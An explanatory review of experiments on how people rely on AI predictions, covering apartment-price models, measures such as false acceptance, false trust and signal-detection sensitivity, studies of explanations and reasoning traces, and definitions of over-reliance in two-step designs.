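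To prevent this, the researchers collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning any model. They analysed 999 participants, some of whom saw the hidden eight-feature model under the label "Human Expert". The average weights on the ordinary apartments were:

| Source of the advice | Weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Visible model, two features | 0.64 |
| Visible model, eight features | 0.64 |
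| Hidden model, two features | 0.55 |
| Hidden model, eight features | 0.60 |
| "Human Expert" | 0.61 |

The label made no significant difference. There was also no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, the comparison the researchers had preregistered. They concluded that people had again followed the two models about equally.

That conclusion depends a good deal on which groups are compared. An analysis of all four model groups in the paper's appendix shows that people gave visible models more weight than hidden ones (p = 0.001). The corresponding analysis for experiment 1 shows the reverse, with people staying slightly further from visible models on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Both differences are small, but they suggest that showing people a model's workings can make them follow it a little more or a little less, depending on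 when they see it and how the researcher scores them. The preregistered comparison does not show this.

More surprisingly, visible models no longer made people worse at correcting mistakes in experiment 3. The researchers found no significant difference between people with visible and hidden models on either unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a two-part explanation.

Information overload is one part of the explanation. A screen full of multipliers draws attention away from the facts about the apartment, so people may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. In experiment 3, participants had already priced every apartment with no model on the screen, which gave them a chance to notice such oddities.

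The other part is anchoring, the tendency for a number in view to pull later estimates towards it. In experiments 1 and 2, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the two-feature formula could guess the model's inflated prediction fairly well, so the number on their screen was high. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. Their guesses about the model were wrong, but seeing a lower number may have helped them price the apartment. In experiment 3, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

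Both parts fit the results, but experiment 3 can't confirm either, because it changed several things at once. Besides making their own estimates first, participants no longer guessed the model's predictions and practised on three apartments instead of ten, without seeing the model.

### Warning people about unusual apartments

Experiment 4 tested this more directly. The researchers recruited 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model, and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction, so that guess could no longer act as an anchor. Only half the participants saw the formula. In both groups, the researchers also showed some people a red message above each unusual apartment, pointing out its odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account.

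There were two unusual apartments, the three-bathroom one from before and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For the 726-square-foot apartment, which the model priced at $1.5 million, the average estimates were:

| | Visible model | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without a warning, people again corrected the model's mistakes less when the model was visible. So the effect doesn't depend on people seeing their own guess at the model's prediction. Anchoring on that guess may still have added to the effect in experiments 1 and 2, but experiment 4 can't show how much because it removed the guess for everyone.

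The warning lowered estimates in both groups and closed the gap between them, as the overload account predicts. The evidence from the 350-square-foot apartment is less clear. The model priced it at $1.1 million. Without a warning, people's estimates averaged $1.03 million with the visible model and $920,000 with the hidden one. With a warning, the averages were still $50,000 apart, though the difference was not statistically significant. The warning may have narrowed the gap without closing it.

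Another explanation also fits these results. Someone who sees $350,000 beside each of three bathrooms has been given a reason for the high price, and may find it convincing. On this account, the formula leads people to believe the bathrooms are worth the money, rather than distracting them from the bathrooms, and the warning makes them doubt it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a warning could either restore attention to the bathrooms or make a bad argument less convincing.

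In experiment 1, people with the two-feature formula stayed closest to the model on the three-bathroom apartment. Overload alone doesn't explain this, since the eight-feature formula puts the most numbers on the screen and so should have done the most harm. Anchoring could explain it, because the people with the two-feature formula were also the best at guessing the model's prediction. Testing that would mean showing people the eight-feature formula without asking them to guess, which experiment 4 did not do.

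The published version suggests warning people when a case may be an outlier, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. These practical suggestions are sensible under either account. The researchers directly tested only the warning, and they did so under favourable conditions. They knew which apartments were unusual, and the model was badly wrong about every apartment that carried a warning. A working system would have to detect unusual cases automatically and would sometimes flag a good prediction. If people lowered their estimates then too, the warning would be making them more sceptical in general but no better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

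### Which way people moved

For experiment 4, the researchers also replaced the absolute deviation, |*m* − *u_a*|, with the signed deviation, *u_a* − *m*. If the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment worth $649,000, an estimate of $1 million is closer to the apartment's value than the prediction is, and an estimate of $1.4 million is further away. The absolute deviation is $200,000 for both, so they would count equally as corrections. The signed deviation is −$200,000 for the lower estimate and +$200,000 for the higher one.

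In experiment 1, the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in absolute deviation on the two-bathroom apartment (p = 0.38), which the researchers read as similar success at catching the mistake. But the same estimates were clearly further from the true price among people with a visible model (p < 0.001). The two measures would have agreed if every estimate had fallen between the true price and the model's prediction, because each dollar further from the prediction would have been a dollar closer to the true price. Some participants must therefore have estimated above the model's prediction or below the true price.

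Signed deviation shows the direction of a person's correction but not whether it went too far. An estimate of $100,000 for the three-bathroom apartment would count as a better correction than one of $700,000, though it is almost certainly a worse estimate. To penalise overcorrection, the researchers would need a true price, and neither of the invented apartments in experiment 4 had one.

The missing price casts little doubt on the main finding. The real two-bathroom apartment was slightly larger and sold for $649,000, so $1.5 million for the invented one is surely too much. Participants' corrections also seem to have been limited. Even those who had read the warning estimated $1.27 million on average, nearly twice the real apartment's sale price.

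### What the correction score can support

All the evidence about catching mistakes comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and in each the model went wrong because it overvalued bathrooms. The 3,800 participants are enough to estimate the average reaction to these apartments fairly precisely. To learn how people would react to other kinds of mistake, such as a model that undervalues a view or ignores a leaking roof, the researchers would have had to test more kinds of mistake, however many participants they had.

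The model also made large mistakes on the apartments labelled ordinary. It underpriced a three-bedroom apartment by $560,000, slightly more in dollars than its $541,000 error on the two-bathroom one, and overpriced a two-bedroom apartment by a third. Nothing in these apartments' listed features looked odd, and a participant who recognised and corrected the errors would have scored badly for not following the model. The experiments tested whether people catch mistakes that come with a visible clue, and a warning about unusual features would not help people catch the others.

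A large deviation from the model's prediction also doesn't show that the person understood the error. The published version defines detecting a mistake as noticing that a prediction is inaccurate and giving a better one, whether or not the person knows why the model went wrong. People with the hidden model could not see how much it added for a bathroom, yet they corrected its predictions more than people who could. They may just have thought that a tiny one-bedroom apartment shouldn't cost $1.5 million, which requires no knowledge of the model.

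A person can get a good correction score by ignoring the model. Participants who saw no model gave lower estimates for the unusual apartments than any group that saw one, so they would have scored best at correcting the model's mistakes without having seen its predictions. Deviation on ordinary apartments therefore matters too, because people who ignored the model would probably deviate more from its predictions there.

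The main finding passes that check. In experiment 1, people with visible models stayed slightly further from the predictions on ordinary apartments than people without them, but closer on the three-bathroom apartment, where the model was badly wrong. Their weaker corrections don't just reflect a general tendency to follow the model more closely, so they are relevant to whether people notice mistakes.

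The participants were also laypeople who were paid a flat fee, had little practice, and judged one apartment at a time. The researchers themselves used the visible formula to find mistakes. They saw that it would add $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, and used this to choose their unusual apartments. Someone with time to look for a model's weak points before anyone uses it may well benefit from seeing how it works, even if the same display makes a hurried user less likely to notice an absurd price.

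## How often users accept wrong predictions

When models predicted apartment prices, researchers had to decide case by case which deviations from the predictions were desirable. Yes-or-no predictions are easier to score because there are only four possible outcomes, in which the user accepts or rejects a prediction that is either right or wrong.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | Correct acceptance | Good advice lost |
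| Prediction wrong | False acceptance | Error caught |

The false acceptance rate comes from the bottom row. It often goes by the name of over-reliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as typically meaning the acceptance of incorrect output. The same four counts give three other common measures:

- The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct predictions that users accept.
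- Judgement accuracy is the share of all predictions that users judge rightly, by accepting a correct one or rejecting a wrong one.
- False trust is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The definition comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

In the earlier invented example, these measures disagree about whether the explanations helped:

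| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Judgement accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| False trust | 10 of 70 (14.3%) | 12 of 84 (14.3%) |

Judgement accuracy favours the explanations, false acceptance counts against them, and false trust is the same either way.

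False trust also depends on how often the model errs. If *e* is the share of predictions that are wrong, then:

false trust = *e* × false acceptance rate / [*e* × false acceptance rate + (1 − *e*) × correct acceptance rate]

Suppose a user accepts 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. If the model is wrong half the time, 42% of the answers this user accepts are wrong. That share falls to 7% if the model is wrong 10% of the time, and to 1.4% if it is wrong 2% of the time, although the user is no better at spotting errors. A false trust figure from an experiment with many wrong answers therefore doesn't apply to a product that seldom makes mistakes.

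Judgement accuracy has the same weakness. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. The paper's own measure weights correct and wrong answers equally, so the same person scores 50%.

The two acceptance rates don't have this problem arithmetically, although people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, which would change the rates themselves. But a user who rejects every prediction has a false acceptance rate of zero, so any claim about detection needs both rates and a way to tell whether users have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of all predictions.

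### Separating detection from caution

When psychologists tested whether people could hear faint tones, a listener who said "yes" on every trial would never miss a tone. To deal with this problem, they adopted signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart) from response bias (how ready they are to say "yes" whatever the case). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how people detect AI errors.

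Applied to AI advice, the theory assumes that every answer strikes the user as more or less plausible. Correct answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. The user accepts whatever lies above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold:

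d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. When d′ is 0, the user accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. The user leans towards accepting answers when *c* is negative and towards rejecting them when *c* is positive.

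In the invented example, d′ is 0.67 without explanations and 1.03 with them, and *c* moves from −0.34 to −0.77. So the users became both readier to accept predictions and better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. If the explanations had only lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of the correct predictions, they would have accepted about 15 of the 20 wrong ones. They actually accepted 12, which is two more than without explanations. Whether accepting more correct predictions outweighs those two extra errors depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which payoff-based measures try to take into account.

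Researchers define the signal differently. Langer and colleagues treat an error as the signal, so a hit means reporting one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit. The choice doesn't change d′ but reverses the sign of *c*, so a reader comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses.

The sensitivity measure d′ is independent of bias only if the plausibility of correct and of wrong answers follows bell curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is especially doubtful, and that testing the assumption requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers. Also, because the z of 0% or 100% is infinite, d′ cannot be calculated for a user who rejects everything, or for one who happens to accept none of the few wrong answers they see. Researchers can pool answers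 across people, but this tends to make d′ too low if those people have different thresholds. They can also use A′, a substitute that doesn't assume bell curves, as *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) does for the explanations that accompany recommendations.

### Explanations of wrong image classifications

The best-known early figure on false acceptance comes from *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), which tested four ways of explaining image classifiers on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 each. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photo to patches of training photos. The photos showed either everyday objects or birds, whose species most people can't identify. Participants did not see the class names, so they had to judge from the explanations.

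In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were in the prediction. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions about the same photo and picked the prediction they thought was correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published averages.

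| Explanation and photos | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ | Right choice of four, model correct | Right choice of four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 33.8% | – |
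| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that explanations lead people to believe a prediction whether or not it is correct. They may be right, but the agreement task can't establish this because every participant saw an explanation. The researchers compared the results with chance and left out a group without explanations, which would have had no basis for its answers once the class names were removed. People who tend to answer "yes" when they have little information would have produced similar numbers.

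The distinction task removes that bias because everyone has to pick one of the four options. It also changes the ranking of the explanation methods. With the bird photos, Grad-CAM had the highest false acceptance rate and one of the lowest values of d′, but it did best in the distinction task when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM did no better than guessing.

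The researchers also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted. When the model was wrong about a bird, 53.6% of the answers based on Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its prediction, twice the share that identified the correct species. The heatmaps gave people some idea of what the model had predicted but almost no help in judging whether it was right. Even so, participants would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, and they wanted larger margins when the stakes were higher.

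*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested deliberately bad explanations. Its 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, and most saw a prediction from the same fairly good model. Some also saw a map of the pixels behind the prediction. Others saw a map from a second model that had learned to use the background, or a random map that highlighted the edges of the photo. The study measured trust by the difference in years between the participant's guess and the model's prediction, the same formula as deviation in the apartment experiments.

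The guesses of people who saw the background maps or the random maps were not significantly further from the model's predictions than those of people who saw no map. People also rated these maps as fairly reasonable, at 5.05 and 4.71 out of 7 respectively, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. However, the estimates were imprecise, and the data were consistent with random maps moving guesses as much as 1.48 years further from the predictions, which Chu and colleagues call a sizeable effect.

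Ignoring a bad map wasn't clearly a mistake either. All the predictions came from the good model, and participants who saw them had an average error of 8.4 years, compared with 10.0 for people guessing alone. One participant said that the model did a poor job of finding faces but that its ages sounded mostly right, and so "sort of went with it". That was sensible, since the predictions were useful even when the explanations were bad. To test whether bad explanations help people catch bad predictions, the researchers would have had to pair bad explanations with bad predictions.

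### Five ways to present an answer

Language models can generate equally fluent justifications for wrong and correct answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested how this affects whether people accept the answers. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited people who had finished high school. People with this background can probably follow an explanation of a problem they couldn't solve themselves.

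Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four of the answers were correct and four were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every right judgement on top of a $3 fee. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only;
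- the answer with a supporting explanation, which another model wrote afterwards under instructions to explain why the answer was correct;
- the answer with arguments on both sides, also written afterwards;
- the answer with a summary of the reasoning trace, similar to what several large AI companies show their users;
- the answer with the full trace.

The acceptance rates and false trust below are the published ones. The last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and *c* to them.

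| What participants saw | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | False trust | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

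Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make users more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. In their view, only showing arguments both for and against an answer helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

People who saw traces accepted correct answers 14.6 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often. If traces had only made people readier to accept answers, both rates would have risen. At the same overall acceptance rate but with the answer-only group's sensitivity, the trace group would have accepted about 67% of the correct answers and 62% of the wrong ones. It actually accepted 75% and 54%. On these figures, traces were both persuasive and informative, and their d′ was level with that of the two-sided arguments. The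 supporting explanation fits the researchers' description better than traces do, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, though it raised acceptance of correct answers by much more.

The two-sided arguments differed from the traces mainly in making people more cautious. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted were correct. If people who saw traces had been equally cautious, with their sensitivity unchanged, they would have accepted about 68% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones, nearly the same as people who saw two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments had the lowest false acceptance rate, so a designer who only wants to reduce accepted errors still has a reason to prefer them. A trace with a warning might work as well, but the experiment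 didn't test one.

Some of the paper's wording doesn't match its own numbers. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, but the introduction says that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased it over that condition. A footnote attributes the high rate for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, and the main text contains no significance tests. Both the two-sided arguments and the reasoning summary led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper's wording suggests that only the two-sided arguments did so. The reasoning summary's margins were smaller.

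The tables also differ slightly. Correct acceptance with traces is 75.0% in one and 76.0% in another. Judgement accuracy with summaries is reported as 56.2%, but the two acceptance rates imply 57.5%. The percentages in one table fit 24 or 25 people per condition and those in the other fit 23 or 24, so the researchers probably left a few people out of one analysis. These differences don't change the ranking much, but gaps of a point or two are too small to rely on.

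### How many people it takes

Even much larger gaps deserve little weight. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, every false acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. The standard error of a proportion near one half is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. The interval is roughly 44% to 64% for traces and 37% to 57% for two-sided arguments. The observed difference is 7 points, but the true difference could be anything from about 21 points in favour of the two-sided arguments to 7 points against them.

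The sensitivity estimates are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.18 for each d′ in the table. The interval for the difference between traces and the answer alone runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the experiment doesn't establish whether traces improved detection. Traces and two-sided arguments have almost the same d′, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. The clearest result is that traces raised the acceptance of correct answers, and even that difference is only about twice its standard error.

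How large would the experiment have to be? Suppose one kind of explanation leads people to accept 54% of wrong answers and another 44%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.10² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. But judgements by the same person aren't independent, since a trusting person tends to accept all four wrong answers. If we assume that answers within a person correlate at 0.1, collecting four per person raises the number of judgements needed by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. Each condition then needs about 507 judgements, or 127 people, five times as many as took part. Detecting the 7-point gap that Palod and colleagues observed would take about twice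 as many people.

The cost is not prohibitive. Paying five groups of 127 people the study's maximum of $5 each would come to about $3,200 before fees. Showing each person eight wrong answers instead of four would reduce each group to about 83 people, but longer sessions tire people and cost more per person.

A study also needs many different wrong answers. All participants saw the same four problems, two of them with wrong answers, and four more that the researchers drew at random. Half of the judgements behind each false acceptance rate therefore concern the same two wrong answers. This makes the comparison between conditions fairer, but an obvious slip in a trace for one of those two would lower the false acceptance rate, and that effect might not generalize to other traces.

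Chu and colleagues made a related miscalculation when they planned their study. They calculated that they needed 546 guesses per condition to detect a difference of one year, and collected about 828, ten from each of 83 people. If the correlation between guesses from the same person is 0.1, these carry as much information as about 436 independent guesses, fewer than the plan required.

### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

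Before showing the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Participants who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better with the arguments, judging 64.0% correctly, compared with 47.4% with no explanation.

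Among people who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was slightly higher with traces than with two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%), and false trust was slightly lower (43.9% against 45.9%). The researchers still recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure of themselves.

These groups are too small to support much advice. The 61.5%, for example, is what 8 right judgements out of 13 would give. False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong, which complicates comparisons between levels of familiarity. Each participant saw equal numbers of correct and wrong answers overall, but the model may be right more often on problems that people find familiar. False trust would then be lower for those problems even if people were no better at judging them. Only participants who claimed to know an answer gave their own first, so for everyone else the study can't measure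 relative self-reliance, meaning whether people rightly keep their own answer when the AI is wrong.

After each judgement, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations and 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the supporting explanations after the fact, to defend an answer it was given, so they contained no record of how R1 had arrived at it. The paper gives accuracy, acceptance and false trust separately for explanations that people did and did not find helpful, and from these percentages it is possible to recover the counts for traces:

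| Participant's view of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 43.9% |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 35.5% |

False trust differs by about 8 points between the rows and false acceptance by 62. People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, and half the answers in the test were correct, so about half of those they accepted were correct. False trust alone doesn't show that they accepted nearly every wrong answer.

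Participants rated the trace's helpfulness after deciding whether to accept the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to praise the reasoning that led to it. The decision may have influenced the rating as much as the trace influenced the decision, so the ratings don't establish that a convincing trace makes people less critical. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with deliberately flawed reasoning. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who trusted more detected fewer of the flaws.

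### Sensitivity in other experiments

Larger datasets provide little evidence that explanations reliably improve sensitivity. Berger and colleagues reanalysed 50,390 decisions about reviews and skin lesions, made by 1,423 people in earlier experiments that included 16 conditions with explanations. They found no clear overall pattern in how sensitivity (d′) or response bias (*c*) differed between these conditions and AI advice alone.

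Berger and colleagues' figures for advice without explanations also show how much the choice of cases matters. Across ten datasets, people followed only 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. This gives a *c* of about 0.6, which suggests a tendency to reject advice. Palod's participants had a negative *c* in every condition, which suggests a tendency to accept it. One reason for the difference is that Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. People easily accept advice that matches what they already think, so leaving those cases out lowers both acceptance rates.

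Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's written justification. With about 150 judgements of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students had passed a mathematics test to take part, and because they were already right over 80% of the time without a justification, they had less to gain from one than Palod's participants, who were barely better than guessing.

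*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of AI answers, 60% of which were correct. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of the correct ones. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer themselves 27.5% of the time. With an explanation from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. A change in people's willingness to accept AI answers could not alone have produced both improvements.

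Cohen and colleagues call the second figure error recovery. It is stricter than rejection because someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer but then picks another wrong option gets no credit for catching the error. Subtracting recovery from 100% therefore overstates false acceptance, and using recovery to calculate d′ would mix the ability to spot a mistake with the ability to solve the problem.

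The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles. People with language-model explanations agreed with 84.2% of correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of errors, the lowest rate of any group. The groups did not differ significantly, and some groups saw answers from a different AI model and so faced different mistakes. A description of shapes in a grid may be harder to check than the grid itself, whereas a written argument about a logic question can be compared with the question line by line.

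## Agreeing with the model and relying on it

A false acceptance rate doesn't show how many of people's mistakes the AI caused. Suppose a shopper reads a genuine review, a detector labels it fake, and the shopper accepts the label. The shopper may have thought the review was genuine until they saw the label. Or they may have already thought it was fake, and would have made the same mistake without the detector. Both cases count as false acceptances, but the shopper relied on the detector only in the first.

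Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider this difference ethically important. An AI that misleads someone who was right does harm, while one that agrees with someone who was already wrong only fails to help. The remedies differ too. If the detector misleads shoppers, its designers could make its advice less persuasive, but that wouldn't help shoppers who can't recognise a fake review themselves.

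Correct predictions raise the same problem, as they did in the apartment experiments, where some people may have agreed with the model all along.

### Asking people before showing the AI's answer

To tell agreement from reliance, a researcher needs to know what each person would have answered without the AI. The two-step design, which comes from psychologists' research on human advice, asks people for an answer before showing them the prediction and again afterward. A concurrent design shows the prediction together with the case, so the researcher sees only the final answer.

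A concurrent experiment can still support some conclusions. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, both groups should be about equally good at the task on their own, so a clear difference in false acceptance between them is probably due to the explanations. A third group, without AI, would show how many errors people make unaided, and therefore how many the AI adds on balance. This net figure doesn't show how many answers the AI changed in each direction. If people get 20 of 40 cases right alone and 15 right with the AI, it may have turned five right answers wrong, or it may have turned eight right answers wrong and three wrong answers right.

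Random assignment also doesn't help with comparisons between experts and novices, or between one study and another. The groups may differ a great deal in what they would have answered alone, and a false acceptance rate mixes that difference with the AI's influence.

### Eight outcomes and three sets of labels

When researchers record the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis set out how three definitions of reliance label them:

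- The traditional definition ignores the first answer. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.
- Schemmer and colleagues' definition, called appropriateness of reliance, covers only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree.
- The dominance definition, from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, labels all eight combinations. It is meant to capture how far an AI system sways people's decisions, for better or worse.

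| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
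| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

"Over-reliance" means something different in each definition. The traditional definition covers both shoppers who accepted the wrong verdict. Schemmer and colleagues use the term only for the shopper who gave up a correct opinion. In the dominance scheme, it means abandoning one's own answer for the AI's, even when the AI is right, so over-reliance can be "beneficial over-reliance".

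The dominance scheme also links the combinations to psychological biases. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists "automation complacency" beside the row in which everything is wrong. Complacency may be the cause in some cases, but three right-or-wrong marks can't show why someone made a mistake. A person who was wrong alone and stayed wrong could have thought hard both times.

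### Measuring changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four cases of disagreement into two fractions, which first appeared in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022):

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

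AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Like the two acceptance rates, they have to be read together, because someone who never changes an answer scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance.

Two simpler measures are also common:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

switch fraction = first answers changed to match the AI's / all first answers that differed from the AI's

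The agreement fraction has the original problem, since it includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. The switch fraction excludes them but doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. In a task with two possible answers, it equals relative AI reliance when calculated only on correct predictions, and 1 minus relative self-reliance when calculated only on wrong ones. A single switch fraction for the whole experiment combines the two, so it rises whether people switch to correct predictions or to wrong ones.

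Campagner and colleagues applied a large set of such measures to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time. But when clinicians reading MRI scans were wrong and the AI was right, they mostly kept their own answer. The odds of their keeping it were 6.94 times the odds of their switching to the correct one. High agreement there is therefore a poor measure of how much the AI influenced the clinicians.

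### The same answers, opposite verdicts

In an invented example, two groups each judge 40 reviews that the detector gets wrong. Each review has only two possible answers, so anyone whose first answer is wrong already agrees with the detector.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, and kept | 15 | 20 |
| First answer right, but changed to match the detector | 5 | 12 |
| First answer wrong, and left wrong | 20 | 8 |
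| Traditional over-reliance | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

Group A over-relies more by the traditional measure but resists bad advice better by relative self-reliance. It accepted more wrong verdicts mainly because its members are worse at recognising genuine reviews. They gave up only five correct answers after seeing the detector's verdict, compared with twelve in group B.

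The dominance definition sides with relative self-reliance here. Its measure of automation bias compares the odds of losing a right answer to wrong advice with the odds of keeping it:

automation bias = [lost / (*N* − lost)] / [kept / (*N* − kept)]

*N* is the total number of cases. If there are only these 40 cases, automation bias is 0.24 for group A and 0.43 for group B. A value above 1 would mean people lost more right answers than they kept.

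The two measures answer different questions. The traditional measure suits a marketplace that wants to know how many of the detector's errors will get past its users. That marketplace should prefer group B, which lets through 20 instead of 25. Relative self-reliance better shows whether the detector misleads people, but its comparison of the two groups isn't quite fair. Group B got 32 reviews right alone, and these probably include difficult ones that group A got wrong. People may be less sure of their answers to difficult reviews and give them up more easily, so group B could have a lower score without being more gullible.

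Relative self-reliance also uses less of the data. Campagner and colleagues object that measures using only some of the cases have wider confidence intervals and are harder to interpret. In the example, group A's score depends on only 20 answers. With samples this small, neither difference between the groups would be statistically clear.

### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, in a two-step design with a classifier's predictions as the advice. Half the participants also saw LIME's word highlights. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

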